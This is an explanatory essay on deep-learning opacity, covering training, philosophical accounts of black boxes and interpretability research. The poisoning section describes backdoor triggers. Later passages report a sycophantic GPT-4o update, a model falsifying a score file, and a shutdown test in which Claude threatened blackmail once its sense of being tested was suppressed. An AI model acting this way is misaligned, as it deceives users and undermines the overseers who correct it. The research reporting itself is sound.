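# Why deep learning is called a black box, and what theory would make trained models predictable and harder to poison

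## How a neural network is trained, and what can be seen of it

Deep learning is the method behind most current artificial intelligence, including the language models that answer questions and write software. It adjusts the numbers inside a very large mathematical function, called a neural network, until the function's outputs fit a collection of examples. A developer can look at every number in a trained network and every example used to train it, so the common name "black box", meaning a device whose workings nobody can see, is not literally accurate. But the developer usually cannot say why the network gives a particular answer, or predict what a particular collection of examples will teach it. Because the effect of the examples is hard to predict, someone who slips a few into the collection may be able to change how the finished system behaves, and an inspection of the system may not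 reveal the change.

### A function with adjustable numbers

Jurafsky and Martin (2026), in *Speech and Language Processing*, describe a neural network as a set of small computing units, and trace the word "neural" to a 1940s model of the neuron that no longer guides the field. Each unit multiplies each of its input numbers by a weight, adds up the products and one further number, the bias, and passes the sum through a simple fixed nonlinear function, such as one that squashes it into the range from 0 to 1. The units are arranged in layers, and the outputs of one layer are the inputs of the next, so the whole network is a composition of simple functions. The nonlinearity is needed because any number of purely linear layers would be equivalent to a single linear layer.

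Training adjusts the network's weights and biases, which are called its parameters. Meta's largest Llama 3.1 model has 405 billion parameters, and some models have trillions. Training does not change the network's architecture, which specifies how many layers there are, which units feed into which, and what function each unit applies.

A language model is a network that takes in text and outputs a probability for every possible next token (a word or part of a word). After "So long and thanks for", the example model in Jurafsky and Martin gives "all" a probability of 0.44 and "the" 0.33. To write, the system picks a token from this distribution, adds it to the text and runs the network again.

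### One example, one step

Before training, a network's parameters hold arbitrary values and its outputs are useless. Training adjusts the parameters to reduce the loss, a single number that grows as the outputs depart from the correct ones. The usual loss, cross-entropy, is minus the natural logarithm of the probability that the network gave to the correct answer. In an example from the same textbook's chapter *Logistic Regression*, a classifier gives a probability of 0.70 that a film review is positive. If the review is positive, the loss is 0.36. If it is negative, the classifier gave the correct answer a probability of only 0.30, and the loss is 1.2. The loss is a stand-in for what the developer wants. *Language Models* (2023), a guide for lay readers, recommends keeping the loss close to the method of evaluation, but the two can still differ.

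Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. For each parameter, calculus gives a slope, which is how fast the loss would rise if that parameter increased slightly and all the others stayed put. The list of all the slopes is the gradient. The algorithm moves each parameter a little way against its slope:

new value = old value − learning rate × slope

The developer chooses the learning rate. If it is too large the steps overshoot, and if it is too small training takes too long.

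*Logistic Regression* works through one training step on a model small enough to follow by hand, a single unit that estimates the probability that a review is positive. Its inputs are the numbers of positive words, x₁, and negative words, x₂, in the review. The unit computes z = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + b and converts z into the probability p = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Its three parameters, w₁, w₂ and b, all start at 0, and the learning rate is 0.1. The training example is a positive review with three positive words and two negative ones.

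With every parameter at zero, z is 0 and p is 0.5. For this model, the slope for each weight is (p − y) times the matching input, where y is 1 for a positive review and 0 for a negative one. The slopes are therefore −0.5 × 3 = −1.5 for w₁, −0.5 × 2 = −1.0 for w₂, and −0.5 for the bias. One step against these slopes sets w₁ to 0.15, w₂ to 0.10 and b to 0.05. On the same review, z is now 0.70 and p is 0.67, and the loss has fallen from 0.69 to 0.40.

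The example has left its mark, and part of the mark is wrong. The weight on negative words has gone up, so the model now treats a negative word as a sign of a good review, merely because this good review happened to contain two. The textbook expects later negative reviews to push w₂ below zero. Suppose the next example is a negative review with no positive words and three negative ones. A second step by the same rule takes w₂ down to −0.076. But the size of that correction depends on where the first example left the parameters, so the order of the two reviews matters. Starting again from zero with the negative review first produces a different model from the same data:

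| Order of training | w₁ | w₂ | b | p, positive training review | p, negative training review | p, new review |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Positive review first | 0.150 | −0.076 | −0.009 | 0.57 | 0.44 | 0.48 |
| Negative review first | 0.176 | −0.033 | 0.009 | 0.62 | 0.48 | 0.52 |

Both models put both training reviews on the correct side of 0.5, but they disagree about the new review, which has one positive word and three negative ones. More training would eventually remove this disagreement. Models of this kind, called logistic regression, have a convex loss with at most one minimum, so with enough further steps training approaches the same solution whatever the order of the examples. The loss of a network with several layers is not convex, and gradient descent can settle in different places depending on where it starts and the order of the examples.

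In larger networks, an algorithm called backpropagation works backwards from the loss through the layers to calculate the slope for every parameter. The parameters start as small random numbers, because units that began identical would receive identical updates and stay identical. Developers usually average the gradient over a mini-batch of perhaps 512 or 1,024 examples before each step, which makes the steps less erratic and combines each example's effect with those of hundreds of others.

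### From raw text to a chatbot

Large language models go through the same procedure on a vast scale. In pretraining, the network predicts each next token in a body of text, and the loss at each position is the negative log of the probability it gave to the actual next token. Nobody has to label the text, because it already contains the correct answers. Open models train mainly on text from Common Crawl, a non-profit's series of web snapshots with billions of pages each, after filters have removed duplicates and some unwanted material. Llama 3.1's training data contained more than 15 trillion tokens, and a person reading five tokens a second, day and night, would need about 95,000 years to finish it.

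Fine-tuning is further training of a pretrained network on new data, usually far less of it. A model that has only been pretrained continues text and does not reliably follow instructions. When a user told an early GPT model from the company OpenAI to translate "The small dog" into French, it continued in English with a sentence about the dog crossing the road. Developers therefore train the model first on instructions with suitable responses, then on pairs of responses that people or other models have ranked. Finally, they reward answers that a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. The preferred response in a ranked pair can be inaccurate, as in one that Jurafsky and Martin reproduce, which says that Americans call all bottled processed food "smoothies". Training on such pairs still seems to help, provided the preferred response is better than the other one, so even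 in fine-tuning the content of an example is a poor guide to its effect.

A common measure of a pretrained model is its perplexity on text outside the training data. Jurafsky and Martin define the perplexity of a text of n tokens as the nth root of one over the probability that the model assigns to the whole text. This equals the exponential of the average loss per token. A model that gave every correct token a probability of one quarter would have a perplexity of 4. Lower perplexity is better, but scores are comparable only between models that split text into tokens in the same way. Because perplexity is an average, a model can also score well while behaving badly on some rare kind of input.

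Generalisation is how a trained model behaves on any input outside its training data. Theorists treat the source of those data as a probability distribution over possible examples, called the training distribution. New inputs from the same source are easier for a model to handle than inputs from another time or other conditions, which specialists call out-of-distribution. A low training loss is little evidence that a model will do well on out-of-distribution inputs.

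### What is open to inspection

Simon, Kunin and colleagues (2026), in *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning*, list the components of any deep learning system: the architecture, the data, the task (the loss to minimise), the learning rule, the initial values, and settings such as the learning rate. All of these are explicit. Whoever runs the training can also record every weight, gradient, loss value and activation (the number a unit outputs for a given input) at every step. "Nothing about the learning process is hidden," they write, and few sciences can measure their objects so freely. With a closed model, only the company has this access. The makers of open-weight models such as Llama release the parameters to everyone, but not necessarily the training data.

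The result of training is still hard to predict. In the review classifier, one can point to the example that pushed w₂ up. The same kind of arithmetic produces a network of 405 billion parameters, but there a great many batches have adjusted each parameter, and its effect on an output depends on the values of the others. Simon and colleagues attribute the difficulty to complexity rather than opacity. In their account, the components interact in nonlinear, coupled and high-dimensional ways, and no one has so far found a simple description of the data, even though anyone with access can read any sample. Whether that explanation is enough depends on which meaning of opacity one has in mind. Developers can forecast some aggregate quantities, such as how the loss falls as models and datasets grow, but they often discover which behaviours a given dataset produces only after training.

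OpenAI has described two such discoveries. On 25 April 2025 it released an update to GPT-4o, a model behind its chatbot ChatGPT, that made the model noticeably more sycophantic. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the model validated users' doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions in ways the company had not intended. OpenAI began withdrawing the update three days later.

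In the other, probably more instructive case, OpenAI's models used goblins and gremlins in their metaphors more and more often, starting with GPT-5.1. OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) contrasts this habit with ordinary faults, which show up in a test score or a training metric and can be traced to a specific change. The habit developed gradually over several generations of models, and the company attributes it to small incentives in training. According to The Decoder's *ChatGPT's goblin obsession may be hilarious*, OpenAI switched off the chatbot personality involved, removed a faulty reward signal and filtered creature words out of the training data. By then the training of GPT-5.5 had already begun, and the new model had the habit too. As a workaround, OpenAI added a written instruction to its coding tool not to talk about goblins unless the user's request called for it. OpenAI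 had access to the data, weights and reward signals throughout, which let it trace the cause once people had noticed the goblins but did not help it foresee them.

### Poisoned data, backdoors and triggers

Those effects were accidents, but an attacker can try to produce similar ones on purpose. Data poisoning means adding or altering training examples to change what the trained model does. NIST (2025), the US standards institute, defines it by the attacker's control over part of the training data. Because much pretraining text comes from the open web, an outsider can sometimes gain that control by publishing web pages.

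A backdoor is a planted behaviour that appears only when the input contains a certain trigger. In an image-recognition example from NIST, the trigger is a square of white pixels, and the model assigns the attacker's chosen label to pictures that contain it. In language models the trigger is often a word or phrase, but it can be less specific. *ToxScreen* (2026), a benchmark for detecting poisoned language models, includes one backdoor triggered by a statement that the year is 2027, where the clean prompts give 2026, and another triggered by prompts in Gen-Z slang, where no fixed string marks the poisoned examples. In another, the trigger is the name "Joe Biden", which appears nowhere in the training data, so searching the data for it would find nothing. The benchmark counts an attack as stealthy when the change in behaviour is hard to detect, auditors struggle to elicit it, and only the intended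 trigger sets it off. A model with such a backdoor can have a low perplexity and pass ordinary tests, because those tests are unlikely to contain the trigger.

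## What "black box" means when everything can be inspected

An outsider who can only send questions to a company's model may call it a black box, and so may an engineer at the company who has all its weights, but for different reasons. In 2016 Jenna Burrell, a sociologist of technology, distinguished three sources of opacity in machine learning: secrecy, when a company or a state conceals how its system works; lack of technical skill, since most people cannot read code; and the nature of the algorithms, which optimise over so many dimensions at once that the result does not match the way people reason. Publishing the weights would end the secrecy, and education would give more people the skill, but the engineer already has both access and skill and still cannot say why the model answers as it does.

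### Following every step

In an influential definition, the philosopher Paul Humphreys calls a process epistemically opaque to a person at a given time if the person does not know every element of it that matters for knowledge. He calls it essentially opaque if a being of that person's kind could never know them all. Opacity therefore depends on the person and can change as people learn more. But the definition leaves open which elements matter. A neural network is transparent to anyone with a copy if the elements that matter are the weights and the operations on them, but a large network is opaque to everybody if they include the part that each weight plays in producing an answer.

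Humphreys once suggested that a computation would become transparent if one could slow it down enough for a person to examine each step. Creel, in *Transparency in Complex Computational Systems*, gives two reasons to doubt this. Checking a long program line by line could take more than a lifetime, so a program that is transparent in principle may never be transparent in practice. And a person who did finish might still not understand how the steps combine to produce the result, or how much each contributed. The computer scientist Zachary Lipton proposes counting a model as transparent if a person can work through every calculation behind a prediction in a reasonable time. This proposal has a related problem, because some inputs are easy to trace, such as one that immediately triggers an error message, but tracing them reveals little about the rest of the program.

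Creel therefore divides transparency by level. Functional transparency is knowing which algorithm a program carries out, meaning the high-level rules that turn inputs into outputs. Structural transparency is knowing how the code implements that algorithm. Run transparency is knowing what happened on one occasion, with particular hardware and data. A person can have any of these without the others. Cosmologists who knew what they wanted to calculate found errors in standard software only when they compared the results of two packages. Reading the code would not show that a cosmic ray had flipped a bit in a balloon-borne telescope.

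A deep network is only partly transparent on this scheme. Its owner can inspect the code, the run and the learning algorithm, but the learned algorithm lacks functional transparency, because no programmer wrote it and nobody can state its rules. Physicists at the Large Hadron Collider faced this problem when they considered using deep learning to decide which particle collisions to keep, about 100 out of 600 million each second. They could not have explained why the system discarded the rest.

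Florian Boge, another philosopher of science, distinguishes two kinds of opacity. How-opacity is not knowing how a network changes its function in response to data during training. What-opacity is not knowing what it has learned, that is, which features of the data its success depends on. Boge treats these as separate problems because researchers can work on one while ignoring the other. Chang and colleagues, for example, reweighted data from simulated particle collisions to remove all information about the mass of a hypothetical particle. A network then could not tell one version of the particle from the background, but it could still detect another version to some extent until the physicists also removed information about the directions in which the measurable particles flew. They found out what the network was using without looking at how training had changed its weights. But they knew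 which quantities to remove because they had simulated the collisions themselves, and they might not have known what to look for in data from an unknown source.

### Two definitions

In 2024 Anders Søgaard, of the University of Copenhagen, defined a similar distinction more exactly. A network is inference-opaque if experts who inspect it cannot say, in general, why it gives a certain output for a certain input. It is training-opaque if they cannot say, in general, how the training data produced its parameters. Because these experts can inspect everything, neither kind of opacity is due to secrecy or lack of skill. The words "in general" mean that explaining one easy case is not enough.

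A doctor can justify a cancer diagnosis by pointing to a patch on the X-ray or by recalling earlier patients with the same symptoms. Inference-opacity blocks the first kind of explanation, from the input, and training-opacity blocks the second, from past examples. Explanations from past examples are unreliable even when researchers can produce them. Søgaard observes that if two networks start from different random values and see the same examples in the same order, different examples will influence each one, because an example's effect depends on the state of the network when the network sees it.

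Boge's how-opacity is close to training-opacity. What-opacity is harder to match with inference-opacity, because Boge thinks only deep networks have it, while people commonly call several other kinds of large model inference-opaque too.

### Adding one property at a time

Various writers have attributed the opacity of deep networks to five properties: their size, their use of continuous values instead of discrete symbols, their nonlinearity, their parameters' lack of assigned meaning (which Søgaard calls instrumentality), and their incremental learning from one small batch of examples after another. Søgaard's test is to add one of these properties to a small model that everyone counts as transparent and see whether the result is opaque. If it is, that property is sufficient for opacity. The reverse test, removing a property from a deep network to see whether it becomes transparent, fails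 if opacity has several sources, just as a book that is hard because of both its topic and its long sentences stays hard after an editor shortens the sentences.

A person can build a small decision tree or a small naive Bayes classifier by hand, taking the data in any order, and see why it gives a particular answer. A decision tree is a nested set of if-then rules learned from data. For example, a tree might put red cylinders and blue boxes in one class and red boxes and blue cylinders in the other. A naive Bayes classifier counts how often each feature occurs in each class and combines the resulting probabilities as if the features were independent.

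| Property added | Sufficient for inference-opacity? | Sufficient for training-opacity? |
|---|---|---|
| Size | Yes | No |
| Continuity | No | No |
| Nonlinearity | No | No |
| Parameters without assigned meaning | No | No |
| Incremental training | No | Yes, unless the order of the data provably makes no difference |

Size produces inference-opacity because human memory is limited. If a short film review contains four positive words and two negative ones, a person can explain that the positive words outweighed the negative ones. As reviews get longer, the list of words that mattered becomes too long to keep in mind, and often no shorter list would do. It can also be hard to tell whether two large networks compute the same function, since ten units in a layer can be arranged in more than 3.6 million orders without changing the output. But size does not make training opaque, since each number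 in even a very large naive Bayes model is a frequency that anyone can count in the data.

Naive Bayes works with continuous probabilities and decision trees are nonlinear, yet both are considered transparent, so neither continuity nor nonlinearity alone makes a model a black box. The most common nonlinear function in deep networks is flat up to a threshold and then rises in a straight line, which is no harder to understand than a tax that starts above a certain income. On parameters without assigned meaning, Søgaard compares a network's internal units to compound quantities such as mass, the product of volume and density. A small decision tree that tested an object's mass would still be easy to follow.

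Incremental training produces training-opacity because the final parameters can depend on the order of the examples, which developers often do not record. Søgaard holds that even a network with two parameters would be training-opaque, since thousands or millions of examples may have adjusted each of them. Some incremental methods avoid this problem, such as ID5R, which builds the same decision tree from the same data in any order. Inference-opacity, by contrast, does not depend on how the weights were produced. A random initialisation could, with very small probability, give exactly the same weights as training, and the two identical networks would be equally hard to understand.

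### Doubts about the verdicts

The verdict on incremental training is probably the easier one to question. The three-parameter review classifier described earlier learned incrementally, and the order of its two examples changed the result, yet a reader with pencil and paper can account for every digit of its weights. Søgaard's two-parameter network must then be opaque because its training record is missing or because training took millions of steps. Developers can keep the record, and Søgaard accepts that what shaped a network is accessible to someone who has its training history. With the record kept, the trouble looks like size again, this time in the number of steps. He estimates that summarising the history of a network with n parameters and m batches means dealing with at least m × n² interactions, or 10¹⁸ for a million of each. Sensitivity to order still matters because it rules out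 the shortcut that naive Bayes allows, which is to calculate the final numbers directly from totals.

Søgaard also uses "size" broadly in the verdict on inference-opacity. When a critic objects that a long chain of nonlinear functions is hard to follow, or that a unit combining hundreds of inputs has no graspable meaning, Søgaard answers that the difficulty comes from the length of the chain or the number of inputs, and so from size. But models with the same number of parameters can differ greatly in how hard they are to understand. The philosopher John Zerilli calls a large linear model intelligible but not fathomable, meaning that nobody can take it in all at once but anyone can inspect it piece by piece. Søgaard rejects this distinction because it would make some very simple nonlinear trees unintelligible. That is a fair objection to drawing the line at linearity, but it doesn't remove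 the difference Zerilli noticed. One can read a single probability in a naive Bayes model without looking at the others, whereas the effect of a weight deep inside a network depends on many other weights.

Søgaard anticipates the objection that the properties cause opacity in combination. He replies that some other methods combine several of them and still count as transparent when small, and that he has found no small model that is inference-opaque. He proposes, as a bold hypothesis, that none exist.

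### A network that a person can calculate by hand

*AlgZoo*, which the Alignment Research Center (ARC) published in January 2026, casts doubt on that hypothesis. It is a collection of networks with between 8 and 1,408 parameters, trained on simple tasks. One task is to find the position of the second-largest number in a sequence. The network for sequences of ten has 16 internal units and 432 parameters, and it is right 95.3% of the time. It takes in one number at a time. At each step, every unit computes a weighted sum of the new number and all 16 units' previous values, then outputs the sum if it is positive and zero otherwise. After the tenth number, the network uses a final set of weighted sums to score each position, and outputs the position with the highest score. The calculation takes fewer than 3,000 multiplications, so a patient person could work out the network's exact output by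 hand in a few days.

Yet ARC's researchers put substantial effort into this network without fully understanding it. They worked out roughly what five of the units do. One holds the largest number seen before the latest one, and another holds the amount, if any, by which the latest number exceeds it. The other three measure how far the latest number falls below some maximum, which in two cases leaves out one earlier number. The researchers could not explain most of the remaining eleven units this way, because their connections are denser. By extending the idea behind the five, they built a 22-unit network by hand that is right 99% of the time, but they still do not know how the trained network does the task. Readers who worked on the problem have since described more of its circuitry, though mostly by observing the units as the network runs rather than by deducing what they do from the weights.

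The researchers succeeded with a ten-parameter network that compares only two numbers. They divided the possible inputs into regions within which the network is linear, and showed that it is always right in most of them. It weighs the two numbers equally to within about one part in 2,048 in the two regions where it can go wrong. From this they deduced an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, very close to the rate they measured. They think they more or less understand a 32-parameter network as well.

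ARC's demanding standard is that an explanation must let us estimate the network's accuracy by deduction from its structure, without running it on sample inputs. For full understanding, the explanation must also leave no more bits of surprise than the bits of selection that went into the network, which was plausibly about 40 bits for the ten-parameter one. Søgaard could reply that "saying why" requires less, or that 432 parameters is not small. The second reply would make the hypothesis hard to refute, because "small" would come to mean "small enough to understand".

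The number of parameters does not explain why the network is hard to understand. If the units passed on their sums unchanged, instead of replacing the negative ones with zero, the 432 parameters would collapse into a table of 100 numbers that anyone could read, each giving the contribution of one input to one score. The nonlinear function causes little difficulty in a single unit, but it makes the network hard to understand when 16 units apply it at each of ten steps. ARC notes that the number of linear regions grows exponentially with depth, so checking them one at a time, which worked for the ten-parameter network, soon becomes infeasible. Because the difficulty requires both nonlinearity and many units applied over many steps, a test that adds only one of these to a simple model cannot detect it.

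Someone could derive an output from the weights without error and still not know why it came out that way, which is a little puzzling. Beisbart's *Digging deeper with deep learning?* is mainly about whether networks help scientists understand the world, but the conditions it collects from the philosophy of understanding apply here too. On his account, an explanation is an argument that leads to the fact being explained and contains nothing irrelevant. The full list of multiplications is a valid argument for the output, but many of its lines could have been different without changing the answer, and nothing in the list marks which ones.

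Understanding also requires abilities, and Beisbart draws on two philosophers to describe them. According to Alison Hills, a person who understands why something is so can explain it in their own words, infer what would follow if the facts were slightly different, and give the right explanation if the outcome had been slightly different. The person with the pencil can find out what happens if the seventh number is a bit larger, but only by doing the sums again. Henk de Regt calls a theory intelligible to scientists if they can draw inferences from it without exact calculation. That seems to be the right place to draw the line between a network we understand and a black box. ARC's researchers can tell without running the ten-parameter network that its mistakes will involve pairs of nearly equal numbers, but they have no comparable grasp of when the 432-parameter network will go wrong.

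### Complexity or opacity

Simon and colleagues would call all of this complexity, not opacity. They are right if opacity means that something is hidden, and Søgaard agrees with them about the facts. Under his definitions, however, complexity causes opacity. Knowing that the obstacle is complexity does not help an engineer explain why a model gave an answer.

The choice of word affects where people look for a remedy. Publication, fuller logs or better instruments can reveal hidden facts, but they help little with complexity, which calls for a shorter description that keeps whatever matters. Such a description may not always exist. Humphreys, borrowing from the vision scientist David Marr, allowed for processes in which a great many parts act at once and nothing simpler than their interaction would describe them. If a large language model is like that, its inference-opacity is permanent for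 anyone with a human memory. Simon and colleagues are betting that there are regularities beneath the complexity, much as statistical mechanics describes a gas by a few summary quantities without following every particle.

Even if Simon and colleagues succeed, the gain may be narrower than it sounds. Their theory would mostly describe coarse averages over training and performance. They say it should not try to describe everything, since a map with every detail of the world would be as big as the world. Such a theory could predict a model's average error very well and still not let an engineer explain why the model gave one customer a wrong answer. Like perplexity, it could also miss a backdoor. To understand the parts inside a particular network, they look to mechanistic interpretability, which tries to work out what those parts do. They hope it will be the biology of deep learning, with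 their own theory as the physics.

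## What interpretability explains about a trained network, and what it leaves out

Mechanistic interpretability begins with activations, the thousands of numbers that a language model computes for every token at every layer. These numbers have no labels, so researchers have to find out what they represent and which ones affect the output.

### From activations to a diagram

The simplest tool is a probe, a small classifier that takes a network's activations as input. To build a probe for flattery, a researcher records the activations at one layer while the model processes flattering and neutral answers, then fits a weighted sum of them that is high for the flattering answers and low for the neutral ones. If the probe works on new text, the information is present at that layer, but the network may not use it. The probe may also have picked up something broader than its label. *Anatomy of Post-Training*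 (Bhalla, Loeffler and colleagues, 2026) used linear probes for single kinds of formatting, such as bold text, to filter training data, and other kinds of formatting became rarer too. The probes were apparently detecting a heavily formatted style in general.

A probe finds only what the researcher thought to look for. Sparse autoencoders (SAEs) search for concepts without a list. Researchers need them because a single unit in a language model usually responds to several unrelated things, probably because the model represents more concepts than it has units. An SAE is a second network, which learns to rewrite each list of activations h as a sum:

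h ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + … + fₙdₙ

Each d is a fixed direction in the space of activations, each f is the strength of that direction for the current token, and b is a constant. There are usually far more directions than units, but the SAE's training keeps nearly all the strengths at zero for any one token. Interpretability researchers call each direction a feature. They, or increasingly another language model, label a feature based on passages in which it is strongly active. One such label is "Texas".

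The label is a guess based on correlation, so the next step is to test it with a causal intervention, which means changing activations while the model runs and observing the output. Given the text "Fact: the capital of the state containing Dallas is", Anthropic's 2024 model Claude 3.5 Haiku answers "Austin". In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025) suppressed the model's Texas features and activated California features, which they had found with a similar question about Oakland. The model then answered "Sacramento". The swap would not have had this effect if the Texas features had merely correlated with an answer computed elsewhere in the model.

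A circuit is a set of components and connections that produces a particular behaviour. According to *ADAG* (2026), which presents a method for describing circuits automatically, researchers first found circuits by intervening on components directly. Because this takes a lot of computation, recent methods estimate the effects from gradients instead. For a single prompt, these methods produce an attribution graph, a diagram of which features influenced which others on the way to the output.

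To draw one, Lindsey and colleagues first build a replacement model, in which 30 million sparse features stand in for the units that process each token position. They copy the attention patterns, which control how information moves between positions, from the original model's run on that prompt. "Error nodes" make up the difference wherever the features fail to reproduce the original activations. With all of this fixed, one feature's direct influence on another becomes a simple product, which *Detecting Unfaithful Chain-of-Thought via Circuit-Guided Internal-External Discrepancy* (2026) writes as:

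influence of s on t = activation of s × effective weight from s to t

The researchers then discard the weak connections, group related features by hand and test the diagram by intervening on the original model. In the Dallas graph, "Dallas" features activate "Texas" features, which combine with "capital" features to promote "Austin". The graph also contains a shortcut to "Austin" that skips the "Texas" step. The error nodes have no interpretation, and because the method copies the attention patterns, the graph doesn't show why the model moved information where it did.

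### A network that adds on a clock

Researchers have come closest to fully explaining a network that does modular addition, the arithmetic by which three hours after ten o'clock is one o'clock. In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer, a small version of the architecture behind language models, to add numbers modulo 113, using 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs. It soon got all of those right but did badly on the rest until it had made about 10,000 passes through the data. This delayed generalisation is called grokking.

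The finished network places each number on a circle, like the hours on a clock face. It stores a number a as cos(wa) and sin(wa), where w = 2πk/113 and the whole number k, the frequency, sets how far apart neighbouring numbers lie. Its middle layers then add the two angles by means of a standard identity, with a matching one for the sine:

cos(w(a + b)) = cos(wa)cos(wb) − sin(wa)sin(wb)

For every candidate answer c, the last step computes cos(w(a + b − c)), which reaches its maximum of 1 when c is correct. With only one frequency, a wrong answer can score almost as high as the right one. At frequency 14, for example, an answer that is off by 8 scores 0.998. The network therefore adds the scores from five frequencies (14, 35, 41, 42 and 52). If all five counted equally, the same wrong answer would score about 1.4 in total, and the right one would score 5.

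Nanda and colleagues could check this account on every possible input. A weighted sum of the five cosines explains 95% of the variance in the network's output scores. Of the 512 units in the middle layer, 433 mostly follow a single frequency. Removing any of the five frequencies from the scores seriously harms performance. Removing everything else lowers the loss by 70%, so the part that the formula omits seems to be noise.

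A high percentage of explained variance alone would not have been enough. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) found that some similar networks that add modulo 59 use a different method. These networks also put the numbers on circles, but instead of adding angles, they take the midpoint between the two numbers and work out which slice of the disc it falls in, hence "pizza". Unlike the clock, this method has trouble with two numbers on opposite sides of the circle, because their midpoint is at the centre, where all the slices meet. A pizza network was right 32.8% of the time with only one of its circles and 91.4% with three.

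On each of the pizza network's circles, the pizza formula explained 99% of the variance in the scores, but the clock formula still explained about 75%. In artificial examples from *Grokking Can Be Steered* (2026), each formula explained 81% of the variance in scores generated by the other. A researcher who had only thought of the clock might take a figure like that as confirmation that the network used it. Zhong and colleagues told the networks apart using predictions on which the methods differ, such as whether the correct answer's score depends on the distance between the two inputs.

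### How much the tools reach in a large model

Nobody has explained a large language model to anything like this standard. Lindsey and colleagues estimate that attribution graphs gave them satisfying insight on about a quarter of the prompts they tried. Their published examples come from that quarter, and even there the graphs capture only a small fraction of what the model does. In one of the best examples, the model wrote the second line of a rhyming couplet, ending it with "rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and another possible rhyme were already active at the end of the first line, before the model had written any of the second, and suppressing them changed the ending. The researchers found such planning features in about half of the poems they examined. In the other half, they could not tell whether the model did not plan or the replacement model had no feature for the planned word.

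The work is also slow, taking a few hours of human effort for a prompt of only tens of words, according to Anthropic's summary of the research, *Tracing the thoughts of a large language model*. Later projects automate parts of it. *Automated Attribution Graph Interpretation via Probe Prompting* (2025) uses a language model to write test prompts and fixed rules to group the features by how they respond. *LLMs Can Annotate Attribution Graphs* (2026) uses language models to label features. Automation saves time, but it cannot recover what the replacement model failed to capture.

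In July 2026 Anthropic published a tool that needs no graph, the Jacobian lens. For each token in the model's vocabulary, it finds the direction in the activations that makes the model more likely to output that token, immediately or later on. The technical paper, *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, defines the lens at a given layer as an average of derivatives:

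J = average of ∂(final-layer activations) / ∂(activations at this layer)

Averaging over token positions and 1,000 prompts separates the model's general tendency to say a word from how it uses an activation in one particular text. Multiplying a list of activations by J and then applying the model's normal output step produces a ranked list of words a person can read.

The list often contains words that appear in neither the prompt nor the answer. With the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", the word "spider" appears on the list partway through the layers. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) reports that replacing the pattern for "spider" with the one for "ant" changed the answer from 8 to 6. These readable patterns hold a few dozen concepts at a time and account for less than a tenth of the model's internal activity. When the researchers deleted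 the most active patterns throughout a text, the model still wrote fluently and answered multiple-choice questions about as well as before, but its success at multi-step reasoning fell to nearly zero.

The lens therefore covers only a small part of the model's activity. That part matters a great deal for some tasks, but most of the processing behind fluent text remains unexplained. The lens also misses concepts that take more than one token to write, and its output is mostly noise in roughly the first third of the layers. Someone still has to interpret the words it shows. While a model was falsifying a score file, the lens showed "realistic", which Anthropic takes as a likely sign that the model was trying to make the numbers plausible. That interpretation is reasonable, but a single word isn't enough to rule out others.

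### Four working assumptions

All these tools depend on assumptions about how networks are organised. Simon and colleagues list four, each of which has good evidence behind it but fails in at least one case.

Linear representability means that features correspond to directions in the space of activations. SAEs and the Jacobian lens both assume it. When researchers subtracted the direction for "soccer" and added the one for "rugby" in a model that had been told to silently choose a sport, the model reported that it had chosen rugby. Such swaps would be unlikely to work so well if the assumption were badly wrong. But in the clock network, the important structure is a circle. A list with one direction per number would contain 113 separate features and miss the angles that the network adds. *On the geometry and topology of representations* (2025) therefore describes each number by a pair of coordinates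 for each frequency. Some of the networks that Zhong and colleagues trained arranged the numbers along lines or looping curves instead.

The second assumption, locality, is that a mechanism sits in an identifiable subset of the network's components. In the couplet, changing the planned word had an effect only at the token that ended the first line. But when Anthropic's researchers swapped "Spanish" for "French" in the readable patterns for a Spanish passage, the model named the language as French and offered Victor Hugo as an author who wrote in it, yet continued the passage in fluent Spanish. Information about the language must therefore also have been available elsewhere. Averaging over many prompts can also mislead researchers about where a mechanism sits. *Finding Interpretable Prompt-Specific Circuits in Language Models* (2026) traces one standard task, keeping track of two people's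 names in a sentence, across several languages. Some components take part in every language, but the signals they use differ between languages.

Sparsity means that each feature matters for only a small fraction of inputs. The Jacobian lens provides evidence for it, since it finds only a few dozen concepts at any moment out of a whole vocabulary. The sparse features of an SAE are weaker evidence, because training forces them to be sparse. An SAE can also split one concept into several narrow features, perhaps one for bold text in web pages and another for bold text in mathematical documents, which makes each feature look rarer than the concept is. *ADAG* cites a finding by Arora and colleagues that circuits made of ordinary units are about as sparse as circuits made of SAE features, so SAEs may not always be necessary. The clock network is an exception to sparsity, because all five of its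 frequencies contribute to every sum.

The last assumption is compositionality, the idea that complicated computations consist of simpler parts that work together. The best evidence is that one part can serve several computations. When Anthropic's researchers replaced "France" with "China" in the same way in four prompts, the answers changed to Beijing, Chinese, Asia and yuan. The 16-unit network from ARC's *AlgZoo* is a counterexample for now, because nobody has found clearly separate roles for most of its units.

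Simon and colleagues hope that a mathematical theory will show when each assumption holds. Until then, a researcher who finds a clear feature in a model has little reason to assume that the rest of it is equally clear.

### Complete explanations or useful tools

Partly because of these difficulties, the field has recently split over its aims. Simon and colleagues describe an ambitious camp that wants a full explanatory science of trained networks and a pragmatic camp that mostly wants interventions for particular problems.

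The ambitious camp can point to what partial explanations leave out. People who don't know a backdoor's trigger will probably never choose to study a prompt that contains it, and even if they did, a method that works on a quarter of prompts might fail on that one. Any sample of inputs may also miss other rare failures, which supports ARC's standard of deducing a network's accuracy from its structure. Lindsey and colleagues give another reason, which is that descriptive work in biology with no immediate use prepared the way for many of the later conceptual advances.

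One argument for targeted tools is that full explanations take a lot of work. Nanda and colleagues needed a great deal of manual analysis to explain one layer doing one kind of sum. Google PAIR, a research group that published a lay guide to a similar network, considered it unclear how to apply the techniques to the largest models, which companies are already releasing. A targeted tool can also be useful without being complete. In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude Sonnet 4.5 acts as an email assistant and learns that an executive plans to shut it down and is having an affair. The model never attempted blackmail, but the Jacobian lens showed "fake" and "fictional" before the model had written anything, and when researchers suppressed such patterns, it sometimes threatened blackmail. The researchers could therefore learn, without a full account of the model, that its good behaviour in the test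 might depend on recognising the test.

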